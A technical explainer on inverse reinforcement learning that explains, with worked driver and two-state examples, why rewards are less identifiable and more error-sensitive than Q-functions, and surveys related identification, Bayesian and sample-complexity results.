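# Why recovering a reward function from observed behaviour is harder than recovering the Q-function

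## Rewards, action values and observed choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer what an agent wants from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. For many tasks, nobody can write that function. Drivers, for example, merge into heavy traffic without being able to say how they weigh speed against safety, so researchers record the driving and try to infer the weights.

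*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem of recovering rewards from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone who sees only the optimal control of a system can recover the objective function that the controller was minimising. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, and Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set the problem out for machine learning in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a large application, a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, which researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on the model improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

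Someone who only wants to copy behaviour can skip the reward and learn to predict the demonstrator's actions directly, which is called behavioural cloning. The reward becomes useful when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past purchases are little evidence of what Danes would do under a lower tax. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates.

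### Rewards and action values

Suppose a driver passes a filling station on the way home with the tank a quarter full. Stopping takes ten minutes and costs money. Driving on avoids both today, but tomorrow the tank will be lower and the car may run out of fuel on the motorway.

Researchers describe such a decision as a Markov decision process. The state s is everything about the present that matters for what comes next, here the fuel level. The actions a are to stop or to drive on. The transition probabilities P give the chance of each next state, s′, for each state and action. Stopping leads to a full tank, while driving on usually leads to a lower fuel level and occasionally to a breakdown. The reward r(s,a) is the immediate payoff, say −2 for stopping and 0 for driving on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the driver gives to the next day relative to this one. A policy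 π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state.

The reward leaves out the future. The action value, or Q-function, puts it back in through the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

The first term is the action's immediate reward. V(s′) is the value of being in the next state, E averages that value over the possible next states using the transition probabilities, and γ scales the average down because it comes later. If the next state is worth −3 on average after a stop and −7 after driving on, and γ is 0.9, then Q is −2 − 2.7 = −4.7 for stopping and 0 − 6.3 = −6.3 for driving on. Stopping is better by 1.6, even though its immediate reward is lower by 2. An observer who concluded from frequent stops that the driver finds stopping rewarding in itself would have mistaken an action value for a reward.

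### How the agent chooses

Real drivers do not do the same thing every time, and most current work assumes a softmax agent, whose better actions are likelier but not certain:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α), summing over all actions b

The exponential turns each action value into a positive weight, and the division makes the weights add up to one. The temperature α sets how much a gap in Q affects the choice. With a gap of 1.6, the driver stops 83 per cent of the time at α = 1, 60 per cent at α = 4 and 96 per cent at α = 0.5. As α approaches zero, the agent becomes the one in textbook reinforcement learning, which always takes the best action. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) describes γ as the agent's patience and α as a measure of its rationality, with larger α meaning more random choices.

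For a softmax agent the value of a state is

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

which is a smoothed version of the largest action value. In the example, at α = 1, it comes to about −4.5, slightly above the −4.7 for stopping. The gap between Q(s,a) and V(s) is the advantage, a measure of how good an action is relative to the state it is taken in. The softmax rule then shortens to α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so anyone who knows α and the choice probabilities knows every advantage exactly.

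Economists derived these equations from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent always takes the action with the highest total value. That total includes a private shock that the observer never sees, such as a sudden hurry to get home. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (also called type 1 extreme value) with mean zero and scale α, the probability that a given action is best is exactly the softmax formula, and the expected total value of the best action is exactly V(s). Machine-learning researchers instead assume an agent without hidden shocks that earns a bonus of α times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. Maximising expected Q plus this bonus produces the same probabilities and the same V. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves the equivalence for α = 1 and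 concludes that no one could distinguish the two agents using only records of states and actions. Researchers interpret the entropy bonus differently, though. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people would care about entropy for its own sake, while Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the bonus as a way of modelling a demonstrator's random mistakes.

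### From choices back to rewards

The observer in inverse reinforcement learning has a list of triples (s, a, s′) giving the fuel level, the driver's action and the fuel level the next day. The observer wants to recover the reward function, but the list doesn't include rewards.

If the driver always took the best action, the list would show which action was best in each state but not by how much. A reward of zero everywhere would then fit any behaviour, since it makes every action optimal, as Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) note in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* A softmax driver's choices reveal more. With the same two actions available in every state, a softmax driver with zero reward would stop half the time, so a driver who stops 83 per cent of the time cannot have zero reward everywhere.

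The route from the list to the reward runs through four quantities, and the observer needs something extra to reach each of them.

1. *Observed choices.* Counting how often the driver takes each action in each state gives an estimate of π(a|s). Cao and colleagues show that the estimate converges on the true policy if the record visits every state again and again. The same kind of counting gives the transition probabilities.
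2. *Differences between action values within a state.* Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = α log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)). The observer has to assume that the agent follows the softmax rule, and has to know α or else accept an answer in units of α. For the driver, a split of 83 to 17 at α = 1 gives back the gap of 1.6.
3. *The level of Q in each state.* Adding 10 to both of the driver's action values leaves the choice probabilities exactly as they were, so the level has to come from outside the choices. A common device is to assume that the reward of one "anchor" action is known in every state, and to combine it with the transition probabilities and γ.
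4. *The reward.* Rearranging the Bellman equation gives r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)]. The observer computes V from the action values, and needs the transition probabilities and γ once more.

Cao and colleagues point out that with n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves a shortfall of n, one for each state. They also prove that for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any value function V, exactly one reward function produces both, so the policy does not narrow down V at all. Moving between reward functions that produce the same policy is known as potential shaping, and it never shows in the agent's behaviour.

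Strictly, then, choices alone fix neither function, because the Q-function lacks the same n numbers. The difference is in how much damage the missing numbers do. In the Q-function they shift all the actions in a state together, and the gaps between actions survive. In the reward they do not cancel:

r(s,a) − r(s,b) = [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] − γ [E V(s′) after a − E V(s′) after b]

Comparing stopping with driving on gives −2 = 1.6 − 3.6. The observer can infer the 1.6 from the driver's habits. The 3.6 depends on how much better a full tank is than a nearly empty one, which the choices at this filling station don't determine. For this reason, Cao and colleagues call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of the field.

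The difficulty disappears if γ is zero, because Q and r are then equal. Geng and colleagues observe that the widely used maximum-entropy methods tend to treat Q as if it were the reward, and Cao and colleagues similarly describe many methods as tacitly assuming a myopic demonstrator. In the driver example, treating Q as the reward gets the sign of the preference wrong.

Some methods estimate the four quantities in order. Geng and colleagues named theirs PQR, for policy, Q-function and reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method for tasks such as robot manipulation, where actions vary continuously. The method starts from a diffusion policy, a model that learns to turn random noise into actions like the expert's. It then uses the slope of log π as the action changes,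 which equals the slope of Q/α after a known correction, instead of comparing pairs of actions. Adding a constant to every action value in a state doesn't change the slope of Q/α, so a separate stage has to estimate an offset for each state before the last stage can compute the reward. On four benchmarks, Chen and colleagues report training two to three times faster than the fastest rival methods in most settings, with reward recovery as good or better.

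### What "harder" can mean

The question is how much more an observer needs in order to recover the reward function than to recover the Q-function from the same choices. "Harder" has at least three meanings here, and recovering the reward function can be harder in one sense without being harder in another.

A quantity is identified if unlimited observable data would determine it uniquely. For a softmax agent with known α, choices alone identify the gaps between action values within a state, but not the gaps between rewards, however much data we collect on the same choices.

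Another difficulty is sensitivity to error. Even an observer with all the required quantities works from estimates and must recover the reward indirectly, through the Bellman equation. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies as a separate difficulty the need to control errors that pass from the estimated policy into the estimated reward. Errors in the transition probabilities or γ also affect the reward, though they don't change the differences in Q between actions in the same state.

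The remaining sense of "harder" concerns how much data and how many assumptions are needed. Here the results are more encouraging than the identification results might suggest. Zhao and colleagues compared inverse reinforcement learning with standard reinforcement learning, where the reward is known and the task is to find a good policy. They found the inverse problem "not much harder than standard RL" in the sense that the number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But they were estimating the whole set of rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. An observer can learn that set efficiently and still not know which reward in it is the expert's own.

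Proofs can settle what is identified, but measuring the size of the errors requires experiments in which the researchers wrote the true reward themselves, and the results depend a good deal on the error measure. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, advise against comparing reward values directly, since rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They prefer to compare how much value the true and learned policies earn under the true reward. This is a sensible way to judge imitation but a poor test of reward recovery, because a method that reproduces the expert's policy has zero error whatever reward it has inferred.

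*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ stay the same, an analyst can compare any two policies correctly by using the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities in place of the true reward. The true reward matters when the transition probabilities or γ change, or when someone wants to read the reward function as an account of what the agent values.

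## A two-state example of what choices reveal

An environment with two states, A and B, is small enough that we can write out every reward and action value and check which of them an observer could learn. In either state, the agent can stay or move to the other state. Any action taken in A earns 0, any action taken in B earns 1, and γ is 0.9.

An agent that always takes the best action moves to B and stays there. B is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and A, one step away, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The Bellman equation gives the four action values from these two numbers.

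We can now add Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to each reward, where s′ is the state that the action leads to and Φ is a potential function with, say, Φ(A) = 10 and Φ(B) = −10. This raises the reward for staying in A by 10 − 9 = 1 and the reward for moving from A to B by 10 + 9 = 19. It lowers the reward for staying in B by 1 and the reward for moving from B to A by 19.

| State and action | True reward | Q, true reward | Shaped reward | Q, shaped reward |
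|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 8.1 | 1 | 18.1 |
| A, move | 0 | 9.0 | 19 | 19.0 |
| B, stay | 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| B, move | 1 | 9.1 | −18 | −0.9 |

The two reward columns are very different. Under the shaped reward, the agent earns 19 for leaving A, loses 18 for leaving B and gets nothing for staying in B, even though B is the state with all the true reward. The agent still moves to B and stays there, because shaping raises both action values in A by 10 and lowers both in B by 10, which leaves the differences between actions unchanged. Under both rewards, moving beats staying by 0.9 in A, and staying beats moving by 0.9 in B.

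This is because the added terms cancel along any path, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Each step subtracts γΦ(s′) for the next state, and the following step adds Φ(s′), discounted by γ. Moving from A to B and staying there is worth 9 under the true reward and 19 under the shaped one. Staying in A for ever is worth 0 and 10 respectively. Every plan that starts in A gains the same 10, so the ranking of plans does not change.

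Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this kind leaves the best policy unchanged whatever Φ is. They also proved the reverse for a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities: no other change to the reward is certain to leave the best policy alone. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe both sides of the result. A designer can use shaping to make an agent learn faster, but an observer who sees only good behaviour generally can't tell the original reward from a shaped one. (Ng, Harada and Russell wrote the added term with the opposite sign, which makes no difference because Φ can be any function.)

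### The proof for softmax agents

With α = 1 and the true reward, a softmax agent moves 71 per cent of the time in A and stays 71 per cent of the time in B. The value of B to this agent is 13.4 and the value of A is 12.4. The difference is exactly 1 because both states offer the same two destinations and differ only in the reward. After discounting by 0.9, the two actions available in each state differ in value by 0.9. Under the shaped reward, the value of B becomes 3.4 and the value of A becomes 22.4, but the agent still moves from A and stays in B 71 per cent of the time.

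The same thing happens in any environment, for any Φ and any α. Suppose Q and V solve the Bellman equation for a reward r, and write the shaped reward as r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]. The proof, which Kang gives for α = 1, is to guess that the new action value is Q̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) + Φ(s) and check that it solves the Bellman equation for r̃.

1. *State values.* Adding Φ(s) to every action value in a state multiplies each term exp(Q(s,a)/α) by exp(Φ(s)/α). This factor comes out of the sum, and the logarithm turns it back into Φ(s). So Ṽ(s) = V(s) + Φ(s).
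2. *The Bellman equation.* Putting r̃ and Ṽ into the right-hand side gives r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] + γE[V(s′)] + γE[Φ(s′)]. The two terms in Φ(s′) cancel and leave Q(s,a) + Φ(s), which is the guess. A given reward has only one bounded solution to its Bellman equation, so the guess is right.
3. *Choices.* In the softmax rule the factor exp(Φ(s)/α) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels.

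The converse says that nothing else is hidden. Take two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, that produce the same softmax policy with the same P, γ and α. For both of them α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so Q₁ − Q₂ = V₁ − V₂ for every action. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action. Call it Φ(s). Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other then gives

r₁(s,a) − r₂(s,a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

which is potential shaping, with Φ equal to the difference between the two value functions. Two rewards therefore produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

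Kang credits the converse to two sources. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked with a two-period economic model and did not put the result in terms of shaping. John Rust had already shown that such models are not identified, and they asked exactly what an economist had to fix for the data to determine the rest. They found that it was the discount factor, the distribution of the hidden shocks, and the current and future payoffs of one reference action. With these fixed, exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions fits the choices, but fixing them at different values gives a different set that fits just as well. Cao and colleagues later proved the corresponding result for softmax agents with an infinite horizon. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to problems with infinitely many states and actions over a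 fixed number of steps, where the reward is also free wherever the demonstrator never goes.

The converse depends on the softmax rule. Suppose the reward in the two-state example were 1 for staying in B and 0 for everything else. An agent that always takes the best action would behave as before, yet no Φ turns the original reward into this one. The rewards for the two "stay" actions are unchanged, which forces Φ to be zero in both states, and then the reward for moving out of B could not have changed. The softmax agent would behave differently, staying in B 84 per cent of the time instead of 71.

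*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of rewards that fit an agent that always chooses the best action. The set contains every reward that makes the agent's chosen actions best, however much worse the other actions are. If other actions may tie for best, the all-zero reward fits too. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and suggested picking the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from other policies. That rule selects a single reward by convention, and the behaviour does not show that the agent has that reward.

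### What the choices determine about Q

An observer who watches the softmax agent for long enough learns that, in each state, it chooses one action about 71% of the time and the other about 29%. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, log(0.711/0.289) = 0.9, is the gap between the two action values.

Economists call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion, after Hotz and Miller's *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* (1993). The usual way to fit models of forward-looking choice was to solve the agent's entire planning problem again for every trial setting of the parameters, which took so much computation that researchers kept to very simple models. Looking for a faster method, Hotz and Miller proved that choice probabilities can be converted into differences between action values whenever the distribution of the hidden shocks is known. They used the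 result to study married couples' decisions about contraception and sterilisation. For Gumbel shocks, the inversion reduces to the subtraction of logarithms used above. If the shocks were instead normally distributed with the same variance, the same 71 per cent would imply a gap of about 1.0 rather than 0.9.

So the observer of the two-state agent learns only the gap between the two action values in each state, which gives two numbers, while Q has four entries. Under the true reward, the softmax agent's action values are 11.2 for staying and 12.1 for moving in A, and 13.1 for staying and 12.2 for moving in B. Under the shaped reward, they are 21.2 and 22.1 in A, and 3.1 and 2.2 in B. Staying in B is worth more than moving from A under the true reward and far less under the shaped one, but the agent's choices are identical, so they don't fully identify the Q-function. *Recovering Hidden Reward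 in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) shows that the same limit applies to diffusion policies, whose actions vary continuously.

The missing number for each state affects Q and the reward differently. In Q, Φ(A) raises every entry in A by the same amount and changes no other entries. In the reward, Φ(A) is added for every action that starts in A and subtracted, after being multiplied by γ and a transition probability, for every action that might lead to A. In the example, the shaping adds 1 and 19 to the rewards for staying and moving in A, and −1 and −19 to those in B. With γ = 0.5, the same Φ would add 5 and 15 in A, and −5 and −15 in B. The two unknown numbers therefore change the reward by amounts that depend on the state, action and next state, and undoing the change requires P and γ as well as Φ.

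Skalse and colleagues make the comparison exact, for rewards that may also depend on the next state. Someone who had the complete Q-function, P and γ could work out the expected reward of every action in every state, but not how that reward divides among the next states the action might lead to. Someone who had only a softmax policy would face the same ambiguity plus potential shaping, and nothing more. Going from Q to choices therefore loses one number per state, which is enough for the same choices to fit a reward of either 0 or 19 for leaving A.

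### Swapping the two actions

In the original environment, all of the shaped rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour. Suppose someone then swaps the controls, so that "stay" switches the state and "move" keeps it. An agent with the true reward adapts by pressing "stay" in A, which takes it to B, and then pressing "move" forever, earning 1 per step.

The shaped reward is stored as one number for each state and action, so an agent with this reward still gets 19 for pressing "move" in A, even though doing so now leaves it in A. It therefore presses "move" at every step and collects a stream of rewards worth 190. If it starts in B, it first presses "stay" to get to A. Under the true reward, an agent that starts in A earns nothing, when it could have earned 9. A softmax agent with α = 1 does hardly any better, because the values of the two actions now differ by 35.1 in each state and it almost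 never picks the lower-valued one.

Fu and colleagues describe the failure in general terms. The shaping terms cancel only if the Φ(s′) in the reward is the potential of the state the agent reaches next. When the transitions change, the stored reward still contains the potential of the old destination. For the rewired controls, a harmless shaping with the same Φ would have added 19 to "stay" in A and 1 to "move", the reverse of what the table contains.

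A potential much smaller than plus and minus 10 has the same effect. After the swap, an agent that always takes the best action goes to the wrong state whenever Φ(A) exceeds Φ(B) by more than 0.5. One natural candidate for the reward already exceeds this threshold. Setting V to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the logarithm of the choice probabilities, which is −0.34 for the common action in each state and −1.24 for the rare one. After the swap, this reward is still higher for the old button presses, so the agent presses "move" in A and remains there. Fu and colleagues also found in some of their experiments that a reward of this kind encouraged the agent to mimic the expert's old policy.

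A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. If the original controls are restored and γ is raised to 0.99, the agent still goes to B under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, it now prefers to stay in A for 1 a step, which is worth 100 in total when discounted. If it starts in B, it accepts the loss of 18 to get to A.

Recording a reward for each combination of state, action and next state would avoid the trouble if the observer could also assume that the reward depends only on where the agent starts and where it ends up. The 19 would then belong to the move from A to B, whichever button the agent pressed, and the shaping would cancel in the rewired environment too. Without that assumption, the problem is worse than before. The new controls produce four combinations, such as pressing "stay" in A and arriving in B, that never occurred under the old controls, so the demonstrations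 contain no evidence about their rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for actions whose transitions have changed, a learned reward can take any values on average over next states. Their result requires rewards that depend on the next state. It does not apply to rewards of the form r(s,a), where the freedom is limited to shaping.

Watching the agent after the swap could help an observer narrow down the reward, but often the goal is to predict behaviour in the new environment before anyone has seen it. Economists call such a prediction a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, worked out which counterfactuals are the same under every reward that fits the data. Predictions agree when a known amount is added to a payoff. If a bonus of 0.5 for staying were introduced in the two-state example,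 the true and shaped rewards would still differ by the same shaping, so both would predict the same new behaviour. Predictions generally also agree when an action is removed. They generally differ when the transition probabilities change, and after most other changes to payoffs, such as a subsidy that cuts a cost by some percentage when the size of the cost is unidentified.

Their main empirical case is a model of American farmland, in which each field's owner decides whether to plant crops and pays a cost for switching between uses. An earlier version of the model set some of the switching costs to zero so that the data would determine the rest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the resale prices of farmland, which they treated as a measure of the value of owning a field in a given condition. These prices are evidence about V, which choices do not reveal, and they led the researchers to reject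 the zero costs. The old and new models fit the same planting decisions and predict the same long-run response of land use to a lasting rise in crop returns. But they predict opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause.

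## How errors in action values carry over to the reward

Suppose an observer has determined the level of Q, perhaps with outside evidence such as the farmland prices, and has estimated every action value with an error of at most ε. The observer then computes the reward from these estimates as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]. Assume for now that the observer knows P and γ exactly.

1. *State values.* Raising every action value in a state by ε raises V by exactly ε, and smaller changes to the action values can't move V any further. So V is also wrong by at most ε. Kang proves this for the softmax agent, and it holds equally when V is simply the largest action value.
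2. *Next states.* Averaging V over the next states cannot increase the largest error, and discounting reduces it to at most γε.
3. *Reward.* In the worst case the errors in Q(s,a) and in the discounted average add up, so the reward is wrong by at most (1 + γ)ε.

Computing Q from the reward can amplify errors much more than computing the reward from Q. Suppose the reward is wrong by at most η, and let ε now be the largest error that this causes in Q. The Bellman equation gives ε ≤ η + γε, so ε ≤ η/(1 − γ). Errors can accumulate because the agent may collect a wrong reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, computing Q from the reward can multiply the largest error by 100, while computing the reward from Q multiplies it by at most 1.99. In absolute terms, then, the reward is not far more sensitive to error than Q.

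### Relative errors

Action values are often much larger than rewards, because each one adds up many rewards. If no reward exceeds R in size, the action values of an agent that always takes the best action can be as large as R/(1 − γ). A 1 per cent error in a number that large may be bigger than the reward. This and the bound above imply that the largest error in the reward, as a percentage of the largest reward, can be up to (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the corresponding percentage for Q. For γ = 0.99, the factor is 199.

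Take an environment in which every step earns 1 and γ is 0.99, so that every action value and every state value is 100. If the estimates are wrong by 1, or 1 per cent, the computed reward depends on how the errors line up:

| Error in Q now | Error in V at the next state | Computed reward (true reward 1) |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.01 |
| +1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| +1 | −1 | 2.99 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.99 |

If the observer's estimate of Q is 1 too high at the current state and its estimate of V is 1 too low at the next state, the observer computes a reward of 101 − 0.99 × 99 = 2.99 instead of 1, an error of 199 per cent. If both errors have the opposite sign, the observer computes 99 − 0.99 × 101 = −0.99 and mistakes a positive reward for a negative one.

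When Q is too high by the same amount c everywhere, the reward is too high by only (1 − γ)c. Economists can make this error by forgetting to centre the hidden shocks in a dynamic discrete choice model. Kang shows that shocks with mean μ shift every action value by γμ/(1 − γ) without changing the choices. A standard Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.58, so at γ = 0.99 every action value shifts by 57, but the computed reward shifts by only 0.57. A large error that is the same in every state distorts the reward less than a small error that varies between states.

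Errors in the level of Q in each state damage the recovered reward, but they cannot be detected from the agent's choices, which do not depend on that level. An error of 1 in the gap between two actions' values would be much easier to notice, because at α = 1 it changes the predicted odds of choosing one over the other by a factor of 2.7.

The percentages depend on where zero lies, because adding a constant to every reward changes the size of a 1 per cent error without changing any choices. If the agent earned 1 and −1 on alternate steps, its action values would be only about 0.5 in size, and a 1 per cent error in Q could cause at most a 1 per cent error in the reward. The percentage error in the reward can be 199 times as large as the one in Q only if rewards accumulate. For a softmax agent, even that limit disappears, because Q also includes future entropy bonuses or favourable shocks. With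 two actions, α = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent whose rewards are all zero has action values of 68.6, and any error in a reward of zero is infinite as a percentage.

### Discounting, transitions and rare actions

So far we have assumed that the observer knows γ and P exactly. The reward is often a small difference between two large numbers, Q(s, a) and γE[V(s′)]. The second depends on γ and P, so a small error in either can cause a large relative error in the reward. In the example, an observer who used γ = 0.98 instead of 0.99 would compute a reward of 100 − 98 = 2, when the true reward is 1.

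The observer also has to average V over the next states for every state and action. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 100 or a state worth 50. After 625 trials, the estimated probability will typically be off by 0.02, which changes the computed reward by 0.99 × 0.02 × 50, or about 1. This error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, so reducing the reward error to 0.01 takes about six million trials. Using a single observed next state instead of the average can bias the estimate. Geng and colleagues derive an error bound for their PQR method that allows for unknown transitions.

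Demonstrations add a further difficulty because the demonstrator decides which actions the observer sees. If the demonstrator takes an action on 1 per cent of visits to a state, an observer who needs 625 examples of it has to watch about 62,500 visits. The observer infers the action's value from the logarithm of its estimated probability. In 1,000 visits the action appears about ten times, so the logarithm is typically off by about 0.3 and the action value by about 0.3α. An action with a probability of 0.1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 visits, in which case its estimated probability is zero and its inferred value is minus infinity.

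With finitely many actions and bounded action values, a softmax agent gives every action a probability above some positive minimum, as Kang notes. But that minimum can be extremely small. At α = 1, the two-state agent with the shaped reward and swapped controls picks the worse action less than once in 10¹⁵ choices.

### Computing in each direction

Computing the reward from Q takes less time than computing Q from the reward. An observer who has Q, P and γ applies the rearranged Bellman equation once to each state and action. Computing Q from the reward requires solving a planning problem, because V(s′) depends on action values that are still unknown. A common method is to start from a guess and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly. Each pass is only guaranteed to shrink the largest error to γ times its previous size, so at γ = 0.99 a hundredfold reduction can take about 460 passes.

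This asymmetry matters in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it using the demonstrations. Researchers usually sample from the updated distribution by proposing candidates one at a time and accepting or rejecting each according to its probability. In PolicyWalk, the original method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, each candidate is a reward function. The algorithm can apply the prior to the reward function directly, but it needs Q to calculate how well that function explains the demonstrator's choices, so it has to solve a planning problem for each of perhaps thousands of candidates.

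Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose candidates for Q instead. Their method, ValueWalk, compares each candidate with the choices directly and then computes the reward in a single step so that it can apply the prior:

R = (I − γP̄)Q

Here R and Q are lists of all the rewards and action values, I is the identity matrix, and P̄ contains the probabilities of going from each state and action to each next state and action. (The prior also needs a correction, the determinant of I − γP̄, because the algorithm samples Q while the prior describes rewards.)

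On a grid of 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds per effective sample (a count that corrects for similarity between successive samples), while ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds. Part of the gain came from a more efficient, gradient-based sampling technique. With that technique added, PolicyWalk took 18.4 seconds, so working with Q accounts for the remaining factor of about 24. On a grid of nine states, that factor was four.

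The faster and slower methods found matching distributions on the nine-state grid, and both left the reward at the goal ambiguous. The demonstrations fitted a positive reward there, but also a mildly negative one, since an agent might head to the goal to end the episode and escape penalties elsewhere.

Bajgar and colleagues also tested AVRIL, a faster method that keeps a single estimate of Q instead of a distribution. For some states, AVRIL's distributions over rewards were much narrower than ValueWalk's, and the true rewards of the goal and of an obstacle were extremely unlikely under them. Treating one estimate of Q as exact had made the reward look far more certain than it was. But ValueWalk, which keeps the full distribution, took between 2 and 19 hours on three simulated control tasks, while AVRIL took between one and five minutes.

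### Estimating every compatible reward

Several researchers have used error bounds like these to work out how much data the inverse problem needs. They mostly study an expert who always takes the best action, and they estimate the whole set of rewards that fit, so that they don't have to pick one by convention. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, gave the observer a simulator that can try any action in any state and also show what the expert would do there. Their bound on the reward error has two parts:

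- *Errors about the expert.* The observer may wrongly believe that the expert takes some action. If the expert always does the same thing in a given state, seeing each state once removes this error.
- *Errors about the environment.* The observer gets γE[V(s′)] wrong because the transition probabilities are only estimates. The possible error grows with V, which can be as large as R/(1 − γ).

If someone then uses the estimated reward to plan in a new environment with the same γ, the errors can grow by another factor of 1/(1 − γ) when Q is computed from that reward. Halving an error takes four times as many samples, so the two factors of 1/(1 − γ) together multiply the number of samples by 1/(1 − γ)⁴. With n states, k actions and a permitted error of ε in Q, Metelli and colleagues need about nk/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

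For ordinary reinforcement learning with a simulator, the best possible rate has (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁴. The two differ by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. However, the fourth power is an upper bound for one method, and Metelli and colleagues left open whether the inverse problem requires it. They also assumed that any reward that explains the expert in the old environment would explain the expert in the new one. This assumption excludes failures like the one caused by swapping the two-state agent's controls.

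In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) did not assume a simulator, so their algorithm has to reach a state before it can learn anything there. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) used the simulator again and proved the first lower bound for estimating the whole set, a number of samples below which no algorithm can succeed on every problem. Zhao and colleagues studied both learning through exploration and learning from fixed records of past behaviour. These three papers replace discounting with a fixed number of steps, H, which plays much the same role as 1/(1 − γ).

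| Work | Source of data | What must be accurate to within ε | Data needed, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Simulator | Q in the new environment | nk/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples |
| Lindner and colleagues | Exploration | Q at the starting state | H⁵nk/ε² samples |
| Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli | Simulator | Every reward in the set | H³nk(n + log(1/δ))/ε² samples |
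| Zhao and colleagues | Recorded episodes | Value of one chosen policy | H⁴n²C/ε² episodes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Exploration | Value of every policy | H⁴n²k/ε² episodes |

In the table, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and C measures how poorly the recorded behaviour covers the policy under evaluation. The rates are hard to compare directly because each work uses a different measure of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues object to Lindner and colleagues' measure, and construct pairs of problems whose distance is 0 under that measure but 1 under their own. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli require accuracy in the reward itself, and an error of ε in the reward can become an error of order Hε in Q.

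The last three rates include an extra factor of n, which Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved is unavoidable under their measure. An observer who wants one reward has to average only one value function V over the next states. Recovering every compatible reward requires transition estimates that give accurate averages for every possible V at once. The same factor appears in reward-free exploration, where an ordinary learner has to explore an environment before anyone specifies the reward. The factor therefore comes from having to cover all rewards at once.

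The rates of Zhao and colleagues support the same conclusion. One of the two factors of n in their rates is a worst-case figure for the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, and it can be much smaller when there are few. Apart from that factor, their rate for recorded data resembles the one for ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data. They achieve it by subtracting a penalty from the estimated reward wherever data are scarce, so that a planner doesn't favour rewards that the observer has overestimated. Their lower bounds confirm the dependence on n when there are at least as many actions as states, but have a different power of H from their rates. Rare actions are also a problem here. If the observer sees only the expert's choices, the general guarantees require every action the expert ever takes to have at least some minimum probability, because telling a rare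 action from one the expert never takes could otherwise require an enormous record.

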